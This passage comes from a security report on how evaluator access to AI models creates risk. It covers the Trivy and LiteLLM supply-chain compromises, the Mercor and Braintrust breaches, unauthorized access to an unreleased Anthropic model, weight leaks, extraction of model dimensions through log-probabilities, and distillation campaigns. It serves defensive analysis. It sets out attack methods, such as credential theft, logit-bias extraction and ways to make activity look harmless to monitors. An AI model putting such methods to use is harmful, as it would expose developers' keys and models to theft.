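The figures for Trivy do not show whether the attacker received or used the secrets in those five repositories. They also exclude private repositories, public repositories with 100 or fewer "stars" (users' bookmarks), and projects that ran the Trivy program without the action. The attack may therefore have put more than five projects' secrets at risk, especially since companies are likely to keep their most valuable credentials in private repositories.

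### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many developers through one interface, so programs that use it often have keys to several companies' models. It can also run as a relay server, similar to METR's Middleman. On 24 March 2026, five days after the main Trivy attack, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. They searched the user's machine for API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

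LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believe the compromise started with Trivy, which they used to scan their code in CI. They suspect the attacker used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The public source code on GitHub remained clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the compromise. Provenance checks are designed to catch this kind of mismatch between source and package.

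LiteLLM believes the attack is linked to Trivy, but it was still investigating when it published this account. GitGuardian also treats the two attacks as one campaign, because the LiteLLM packages contained the same credential-stealing malware.

LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. Yet it also says that anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 may have been affected. The longer window may be a precaution, but LiteLLM doesn't explain the difference or say how many people installed the malicious versions.

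Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. Those who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version were at risk. Some may not have known they were using it, since other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, can install it automatically. An evaluator whose test software installed LiteLLM this way could have had its model keys stolen without choosing to use LiteLLM or Trivy.

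### How common the weaknesses are

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 5.8% of the 382 workflows it examined tied an action to a branch, whose code changes whenever developers add to it. GitGuardian measured the use of hashes, but only for tj-actions. Over six months, about 30% of the changes to workflow files that mentioned the action named a hash. This figure counts edits, so a file that developers edit often is counted many times.

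The evidence on excessive permissions is weaker. The 2025 study found that 71.2% of workflows did not state which permissions they needed. According to the study, GitHub then gives the job's token full write access, but GitGuardian says the default is very restrictive unless a project has changed its settings. The 71.2% is therefore the share of workflows that rely on the default, which may or may not be safe, and doesn't measure how many have more access than they need.

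The study found no workflows with the risky setting that allowed both the SpotBugs and the Trivy thefts, but if the sample were random, finding none in 382 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8% (the "rule of three" gives 3/382 as an approximate 95% upper limit). The average workflow also matters less than the few that thousands of others depend on. A single workflow with this setting at SpotBugs started the chain of attacks that led to tj-actions.

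### What fixing actions by hash would have prevented

Workflows that already specified the hash of a safe version escaped both attacks. For Trivy, Aqua Security recommends hashes as the only reliable protection. Pinning reviewdog to a hash might also have protected tj-actions itself, which the attacker reached through a redirected reviewdog tag. Fixing the version of every tool also makes evaluators' tests easier to repeat.

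A hash guarantees that an action's code has not changed, but not that the code was safe to begin with. Many projects use a program that proposes a new hash whenever an action is updated. At k8gb, an open-source project, such a program proposed the hash of the malicious trivy-action commit, and a workflow then ran that commit. Sharma reports that StepSecurity's monitoring software detected the workflow contacting an unfamiliar address. Pinning an action to a hash also doesn't pin any other actions it calls by tag.

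The Trivy attack gives mixed evidence about whether GitHub's immutable releases protect tags. Aqua says in one place that the feature protected version 0.35.0, the only trivy-action tag the attacker did not redirect. Elsewhere it says the attacker left that tag alone because it already pointed to the commit on which the malicious versions were based. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the redirected tags. Aqua thinks the attacker may have redirected the tags before turning the protection on, which would have locked the malicious versions in place.

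A project that waited a week before installing updates would have avoided all three compromises, because the malicious versions were available for between 40 minutes and a few days. Aqua's commercial product provides some evidence that waiting helps. It deliberately stays behind the free version of Trivy and goes through a separate security review, and the malicious release never reached it. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else installs the bad version first and notices the problem.

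### What separating scanners from secrets would have prevented

A scanner like Trivy needs to read the code it scans, but it rarely needs a model key or the password for publishing a package. StepSecurity found that a GitHub runner loads into memory only the temporary token and the secrets that the workflow refers to. This probably explains why the attackers could reach developers' own secrets in only 5 of the 45 affected repositories. In the other 40, the developers had, intentionally or not, kept those secrets out of the job.

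If LiteLLM is right about how its compromise began, running Trivy in a job without access to the publishing credentials might have prevented the malicious packages. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and a clearer separation between testing and publishing.

Separation works less well when an organisation uses its own machines as runners, as an evaluator with unusual hardware or confidential data might. On such machines, the Trivy malware also searched the disk for saved passwords and keys, so a job with no secrets of its own could still expose those left by another program. The scanner would need a separate machine, or one that the organisation wipes after every job.

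StepSecurity, which sells software that blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses, says such blocking would have stopped the malware's main method of sending data out. As a backup, the malware could upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Most CI jobs need to connect to GitHub, so a network filter would probably have allowed the upload. Aqua notes that the upload needed a personal access token and would have failed with only the job's temporary token. Keeping personal tokens out of the scanning job would therefore have prevented it.

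LiteLLM's users couldn't really separate the library from their model keys, because a library that calls AI models has to run where the keys are. An evaluator can limit the damage from a compromise by using a relay, keys with narrow permissions and spending caps, but the library still needs some way to reach the models.

### What complete rotation would have prevented

Trivy's maintainers knew about the first breach almost three weeks before the main attack, and replaced credentials in response. If an organisation replaces credentials one at a time, an attacker who still holds an old one may be able to copy the new ones. Suppose an attacker holds token A, which can read the place where a project stores its secrets. If the owner replaces token B on Monday and token A on Tuesday, the attacker has a day to copy the new B. To prevent this, the owner has to cancel every credential the attacker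 might have before issuing any replacements. Organisations may be tempted to replace credentials one at a time anyway, because builds and releases may stop until the replacements are issued.

If the vulnerability record's explanation is correct, doing this on 1 March would probably have prevented the 19 March attack and everything that followed from it, perhaps including the LiteLLM compromise. GitGuardian also concludes that incomplete clean-up let one breach become a campaign, and Aqua's own account supports this.

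Rotation after a breach could not have helped SpotBugs in the same way, because the maintainer didn't know about the theft. The attacker used the stolen token 95 days after the malicious proposal, and the maintainer replaced it only on 21 March, after GitHub reported suspicious activity. An automatic expiry date would have been more useful. With a 90-day limit, the token, which had been in the workflow since 28 November, would have stopped working by 26 February, two weeks before the attacker used it. However, an attacker who knew about the limit might have acted sooner.

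Trivy's users had much less time. Aqua published guidance on 20 March, and Docker and Aqua removed the last malicious images on the morning of 23 March. If Trivy did expose LiteLLM's publishing credentials, LiteLLM had between about one and five days to replace them, depending on when it ran the malicious version. In that time, it had to learn of the attack, work out that its own scans were affected and find every secret those scans could have exposed.

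An evaluator in the same position might take longer, because it may not be able to cancel a model key without the developer's help. If one CI job holds keys from four developers, all four may have to act before the evaluator can be sure the thief has lost access. Evaluators and developers could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance whom to contact, and developers could let evaluators cancel their own keys at any hour.

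## Breaches at evaluation contractors and platforms

The malicious LiteLLM packages reached Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to several leading AI developers. Days after Mercor confirmed this, outsiders reportedly used details from files stolen from the company to find an Anthropic model that only about 50 organisations were supposed to have. The Mercor breach had little to do with evaluation, but in May 2026 a separate breach at Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI products, exposed keys that its customers had stored there.

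### Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce data for training AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor mainly helps train models rather than test them, but like an independent evaluator, it holds confidential material from several competing developers.

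In early April, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. The company said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. Its spokesperson did not answer Nolan's questions about what hackers claimed to have taken.

Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data, information from Mercor's internal ticketing system and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors. If genuine, the samples show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports a claim of up to four terabytes.

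The larger figure, four terabytes, probably comes from the hackers, although The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents it as Mercor's finding. The article attributes the breakdown of that total to court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Those amounts add up to about 4.15 terabytes, close to the total attributed to Mercor.

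Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of what AI developers lost. A developer might worry more about a few leaked pages describing how it trains its models than about the recordings and identity documents that make up nearly three quarters of the claimed data. Exposure of those recordings and documents mainly puts the people in them at risk. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

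The Next Web, drawing on Wired's reporting, says the breach may have revealed how Mercor's customers select and label data, as well as their training strategies. A competitor could use this information to build a similar model, a risk that Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor indefinitely but made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating and had not paused its projects. Meta's decision suggests that it took the risk seriously, though it may have paused work before knowing what had been stolen.

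LiteLLM is a general-purpose library, so a company that used it for customer service rather than evaluation could have installed the same malware. Mercor could have limited the damage, as evaluators could in a similar breach, by deleting interview recordings and identity documents it no longer needed and by storing each customer's projects separately with different credentials.

### Claude Mythos Preview

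Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement.

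Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and an anonymous source familiar with the matter. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group gained access.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had seen no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Anthropic confirmed the investigation but not the break-in. According to the news site VKTR, in April Anthropic had also not confirmed whether it knew how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

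SiliconANGLE gives the most specific account of how the group gained access. According to its report, one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to locate Mythos. Other reports are vaguer about the contractor's work. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg as referring only to "a third-party contractor for Anthropic", and CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic's vendors help it develop models. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* cites a report that it was unclear which vendor was involved. The contractor could plausibly have been an evaluator, but the public evidence for this is thin.

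The group seems to have guessed the model's web address. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the guess drew on the group's familiarity with the addresses of Anthropic's other models. Its members belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord that hunts for information about unreleased models, so they may have known these patterns already. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, notes that Fortune had revealed Mythos's existence before the announcement, after details appeared in a publicly accessible database.

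The guess may also mean that the system checked permissions incorrectly. A contractor's employee with permission to use Mythos would probably have known its address, so the need to guess suggests that the credentials were meant for other models and that the system accepted them for Mythos as well. A server that checks which models each credential may use, as METR's relay does, would have refused such credentials even at the right address. But there are other possible explanations. For example, the employee might have had permission to use Mythos but not yet have received the address.

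Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If this is true, the problem went beyond a mistake on one launch day, and the group's credentials gave access to far more than one test could need. This claim has less support than the one about Mythos, because the group demonstrated its access to Mythos.

These accounts describe people using Mythos through a vendor's environment, and none reports that anyone copied the model's weights. Anthropic could stop that use by cancelling the credentials or closing the environment. Meta could not do the same after LLaMA's weights leaked, because people could run their own copies.

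Even temporary use of Mythos could do serious harm. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks. The group reportedly chose harmless tasks, partly to avoid detection, so a monitor that flagged only dangerous requests might have missed them. A monitor that flagged accounts used by several people or from unfamiliar places would have been more likely to detect the group.

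If the contractor was an evaluator, evaluation contributed to the breach by giving someone outside Anthropic a credential that could reach an unreleased model. A data-labelling company with the same credential could have created the same risk. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. That number is Lindner's guess, but evaluators were probably only a small share of the people who could reach Mythos.

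### From Trivy to Mythos

Together, these reports suggest a chain of breaches that began with the Trivy security scanner and ended with Mythos less than three weeks after the main Trivy attack. The evidence is much stronger for the early breaches than for the later ones.

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Trivy attack gave hackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials | LiteLLM's own account and analyses by security companies | Strong, but LiteLLM was still investigating when it published its account |
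| The malicious LiteLLM packages affected Mercor | Mercor's statement | Confirmed |
| The LiteLLM attack gave Lapsus$ Mercor's data | Timing and reported ties between the hackers | Plausible |
| Mercor's data helped outsiders find Mythos | Bloomberg's unnamed source | Weak |

The Next Web, citing analyses by Wiz, Snyk and the monitoring software company Datadog, reports that a group called TeamPCP used the Trivy attack to get a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, then used them to publish the malicious packages. This is consistent with LiteLLM's statement that the attacker probably uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. Both The Next Web and the lawsuit against Mercor give the upload date as 27 March, but LiteLLM gives it as 24 March.

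Mercor's confirmation establishes the second link but not the third, because malware that steals credentials leads to the theft of a company's files only if someone uses those credentials. Nolan reports that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Lapsus$ is better known for tricking people into giving up their passwords, so it might have got into Mercor separately. However, researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, and TeamPCP had said publicly that it wanted to team up with extortion groups. A separate break-in at the same company within days would also be unlikely.

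The only evidence for the last link is the account of Bloomberg's source, which other outlets relay slightly differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez says the stolen data revealed Anthropic's past practices, from which the group guessed the model's location. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used information from the leak that was already public. This is possible, since Lapsus$ had begun publishing samples by 2 April, and internal messages or tickets could easily contain a model's address.

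Doubts about the links accumulate. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the first link, accepts Mercor's confirmation of the second, and assigns probabilities of 80% to the third and 60% to the fourth, each assuming the earlier links are real. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why establishing the first half of the chain doesn't establish the whole.

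Even if every link is real, the chain gave the group only a clue to the model's address. The group also needed credentials, which came from a member who worked for a contractor. Preventing the Trivy attack might have made Mythos harder to find, but that member would still have had the credentials. The group might also have guessed the address without Mercor's data.

### Braintrust

Braintrust sells software for testing AI products and monitoring them in use. Customers can use their accounts to store access keys for AI models, presumably so that the platform can run tests for them. An intruder in Braintrust's systems could therefore collect keys from many companies at once.

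SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust discovered the incident on 4 May, after receiving a report of suspicious behaviour. Hackers had got into one of its Amazon Web Services accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' API keys. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own internal credentials and emailed customers the next day with instructions and signs of compromise to look for. The warning was fast, but the attackers may have had the keys for some time before Braintrust discovered the breach.

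Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* quotes the public notice in which Braintrust advised all customers to replace "any org-level AI provider keys used with Braintrust", meaning keys stored for a whole organisation. By then, the company had confirmed that the incident had affected at least one customer, and three others had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. It had found no wider exposure but was still investigating.

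More customers were at risk than were confirmed to have been harmed. Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had probably stored keys for companies such as Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe. This is an outsider's estimate, and it doesn't mean that anyone stole or used those keys.

A stolen key may have been easier to notice for the three customers that reported spikes than for METR, because an ordinary company's use of models is usually steadier and the company receives a bill.

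Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke the stored keys, add new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. Deleting a key from Braintrust's settings would not stop a thief who had already copied it unless the customer also revoked it with the company that issued it, such as OpenAI. Some customers may have skipped this step, as did many of the website owners warned by Demir and colleagues.

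Evaluation clearly created some of the exposure here. A customer that gave Braintrust a key for running tests created a copy outside its own systems, and a breach at Braintrust then put that copy at risk. Other kinds of software can create the same problem. Blasco warns that each evaluation tool, monitoring tool and gateway (a relay that passes requests to AI models) "becomes a credential warehouse".

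Braintrust's customers mostly seem to be companies building products with models that anyone can buy. Someone who stole their keys could run up bills, but would usually gain no abilities that a paying customer lacks. A breach of a similar platform that stored evaluators' keys to unreleased models would be much more dangerous, even if the platform had far fewer customers.

### Shared accounts, stored keys and guessable addresses

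Developers often close old accounts because a contractor's former workers may otherwise keep access for months. This sensible precaution would probably not have stopped the Mythos group, which reportedly shared the access of one person at a contractor. The Next Web describes that person as a current employee, so the account would still have been open.

Short-lived tokens would not have helped much either if the employee could keep requesting new ones and passing them on. A developer could require each login to come from a registered device. The employee could still run requests for friends on that device, but the group would depend on one person, whose account would show all the activity. For the most dangerous models, contractors could be required to work from a supervised office or on machines the developer controls, though this would make tests slower and more expensive.

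Braintrust's customers had not misused their keys or shared them with strangers, but they could have limited the damage by creating a separate key for Braintrust, with a spending cap and access only to the models under test. Any unexpected use of that key would have pointed to Braintrust, and cancelling it would not have interrupted the customer's other programs. The platform could also let customers keep their keys on their own machines and send it only the results. A breach of the platform would then expose no keys, though it might still expose confidential results.

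Making a model's address hard to guess is easy but provides limited protection. A developer could replace a predictable model name with a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so nobody would find the right one by guessing. But evaluators would have to put the address into their test programs, and some would paste it into messages or leave it in logs. Anyone who stole those files would have the address. The developer would still need to check, for every request, whether the requester is allowed to use that model.

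## What evaluator access can reveal: copying, extraction and distillation

Checking every request keeps strangers out, but it doesn't limit what a permitted evaluator, or someone who has stolen that evaluator's key, can learn from the model. An evaluator who has the weights can copy the whole model. One who sees log-probabilities can learn a few facts about its design, and one who sees only text replies can use them to train a rival model.

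### Weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). CyberScoop reported that Meta approved researchers individually and let them download the weights instead of offering the model through an API. Within days, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. A Meta spokesperson said the company shared such models with researchers to help evaluate them. LLaMA is therefore the closest public precedent for a model leaking through evaluators, although Meta probably approved far more people than a developer would choose to test an unreleased model today.

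In a letter to Meta (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers the company had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers an API, or letting them run the model in a limited sandbox that Meta controlled. Meta had said it wanted more research on bias, toxic comments and false statements, and outsiders could have done much of this without a copy of the weights. With an API, Meta could also have corrected the model later.

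Meta lost less than most developers would have. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta may not have minded wide distribution much. A company that sells access to a closed model would lose both its product and its control over the safeguards.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identify about 38 ways to attack an organisation that holds weights, and say that in most cases a weakness to just one can be enough for an attack to succeed. Every organisation that receives a copy has to defend against all of them. Sending weights to an evaluator also works against two of the report's most urgent recommendations, which are to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who may access them.

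To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each organisation with a copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If only the developer has a copy, the chance of a leak is 2%. If five evaluators also have copies, the chance that at least one of the six leaks is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. The real increase could be larger, because a small non-profit is unlikely to have as strong a security team as a large AI company.

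An employee who is allowed to read the weights can copy them without breaking in, which is why RAND also recommends programmes to detect insider threats. A developer can run such a programme for its own staff but has much less power to monitor an evaluator's staff. It also can't easily confirm that an evaluator has deleted its copy of the weights after the test.

Weights kept on the developer's own servers can still be stolen. About a dozen of the attacks on RAND's list are probably beyond criminals but within reach of governments. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary defences might take about five years to develop. An evaluator's copy would give those attackers a second and probably easier target. Evaluators can use white-box tools on the developer's servers, or perhaps on protected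 hardware that hides the weights from its operator, so there is rarely a good reason to send the weights out.

### Log-probabilities

An evaluator who sees log-probabilities gets much less than the weights, but more than most developers intend to disclose. The reason lies in the last step of the model's calculation. For each new token, the model produces a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far. The number d is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W with V rows and d columns, where V is the number of tokens the model knows. It turns the hidden vector into one logit for each token:

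z = Wh

The vocabulary size V is usually much larger than the width d. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so the lists can vary in at most d independent directions, however many prompts someone tries. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, each list of logits is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Someone who saw enough of them could infer from this that the width was two.

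Log-probabilities preserve nearly all of this information. The log-probability of token i is z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), which subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the differences between logits don't change.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to recover details of commercial models through their APIs. They first tested the idea on six open models whose widths were known. Five of their estimates were within one dimension of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

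With OpenAI's permission, they then tried five of its commercial models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
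| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered W itself, though only up to multiplication by an unknown d-by-d matrix. They chose not to do this for the other three models, so the costs given for those are estimates. They deleted the data afterwards. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness.

One layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion parameters. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, whose calculations are non-linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The width is more informative because it often correlates with a model's total size, which developers may want to hide from competitors.

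The weakness came from two features that seemed harmless. One returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the score of any token, for example to stop the model using a certain word. Access to both made the attack about ten times cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another research team had found the same flaw at about the same time, so secrecy would probably not have protected the models for long.

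Grey-box access could undo some of these changes. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the complete list of logits, so they treated that case as a teaching example. An evaluator who received log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would have almost exactly that access.

To find a model's width, d, someone needs scores for more than d tokens, but an evaluator running a multiple-choice test may need only the scores for the letters A to D. If the developer's interface returns scores for a fixed list of 100 tokens, the evaluator can learn only that the width is at least 100. Adding random noise to the scores would also hide the width, but would make the evaluator's measurements less accurate.

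Even when a test needs the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, the danger from revealing the model's width seems modest. The evaluator has already promised confidentiality, and the developer could reasonably tell it the width directly. Someone who stole the evaluator's key might also learn the width, but could probably do more harm with the model's answers.

### Outputs

Distillation needs no log-probabilities. Someone who wants to copy a model's skill at, say, fixing software collects its replies to many software problems. They then fine-tune a weaker model, the student, to give those replies. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the stronger model's reply, the training adjusts the student to reduce

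−Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where q is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. The student learns to behave like the stronger model in the areas the prompts cover. It doesn't acquire the stronger model's weights, and it can have a completely different size and design.

The stronger model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores that another model can train on. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

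Anthropic published that account in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests across many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

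Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's September report. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare than the totals.

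| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

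The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods but differ by a factor of five. Either the traffic grew sharply during the summer or Anthropic later connected many more accounts to the company.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

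That last claim goes further than the published numbers. As EconoTimes points out, the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

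China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

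Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the accusation about fake accounts. Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic and the US government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's republished version of the story, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), these documents show Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on American models' outputs. The review supports the claim that large-scale distillation happens, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts, which rest on logs that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also has reasons to present the problem as serious, because it competes with these companies and has used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

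### How an evaluation compares

The campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe used fraudulent customer accounts, resellers, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions. Distillers therefore don't need evaluators to reach a model that is already on sale. An evaluator's key might still be useful to them if it allowed enough traffic for a campaign, or gave them something customers can't buy.

The number of exchanges in an evaluation depends heavily on the type of test. In two invented examples, a test with 1,000 questions and five attempts at each takes 5,000 exchanges, while an AI agent test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50 model calls per attempt takes 100,000. The second total is two thirds of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, but less than 1% of the number it attributed to MiniMax.

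A stolen evaluator key may allow much more than the planned test. The thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 of model credits in three weeks. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, that would buy 60 billion tokens, counting prompts and replies. The agencies give a figure of "billions of tokens" for the campaigns of all six companies. One key with no spending limit could therefore supply enough tokens for a serious distillation effort, although METR's key worked only for public models.

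Distillation through evaluator access is also harder to detect. Anthropic says that a single distillation prompt can look harmless, and that a huge volume of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable skills reveals a campaign. An evaluation can look very similar, because it repeats the same tasks many times and those tasks often involve coding or tool use, which were also the distillers' main targets. A developer might have to exempt evaluators from automatic blocking so that their tests can finish, and the exemption would also cover a thief with an evaluator's key.

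Evaluators may also see a model's **raw reasoning**, which developers often hide from customers or replace with a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a test of how much this reasoning helps distillation, in which Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The full reasoning reduced failures by about 30%. This is one company's result on one benchmark, but it explains why distillers put so much effort into extracting reasoning.

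In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had made this much harder for customers. It restricts access to the reasoning of its newer models, blocks requests that try to extract it and puts tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. Anthropic warns that they may move to other companies' models. They might also look for people who still receive the full reasoning, such as some evaluators.

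The evaluator's stored logs may be a better target than its key. They pair prompts with replies, sometimes including the full reasoning, so they are already close to the form needed for training. A thief who copied them would send no requests to the developer, so the developer's monitoring couldn't detect the theft. An evaluator could limit the loss by storing raw reasoning separately from the scores, encrypting it and deleting it once reviewers had finished, but this would make the work harder for others to check.

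**Weaker safeguards** add a different danger, because a model that answers any request could produce a training set on a subject the public version refuses to discuss. Such a set might be small, since its value would come from the forbidden content rather than the number of examples. Anthropic worries that distilled models already lack adequate protections against uses such as biological weapons, and distilling a model with its safeguards off would make this worse.

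Access to **unreleased models** gives a competitor a head start, and MiniMax's behaviour suggests how valuable that could be. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. With an evaluator's key, MiniMax might have had access to the same model weeks earlier. The advantage is temporary, since any determined distiller can use the model after its release, but a few weeks may matter to companies that release new models every few months.

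Someone could also pose as an independent evaluator to gain access. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened its checks on those programmes. A developer deals with few evaluators, and the UK's AISI, one of the most active, assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. The developer's staff can therefore speak to each organisation and review its traffic by hand, which would be impossible for every customer.

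### Limits on outgoing data

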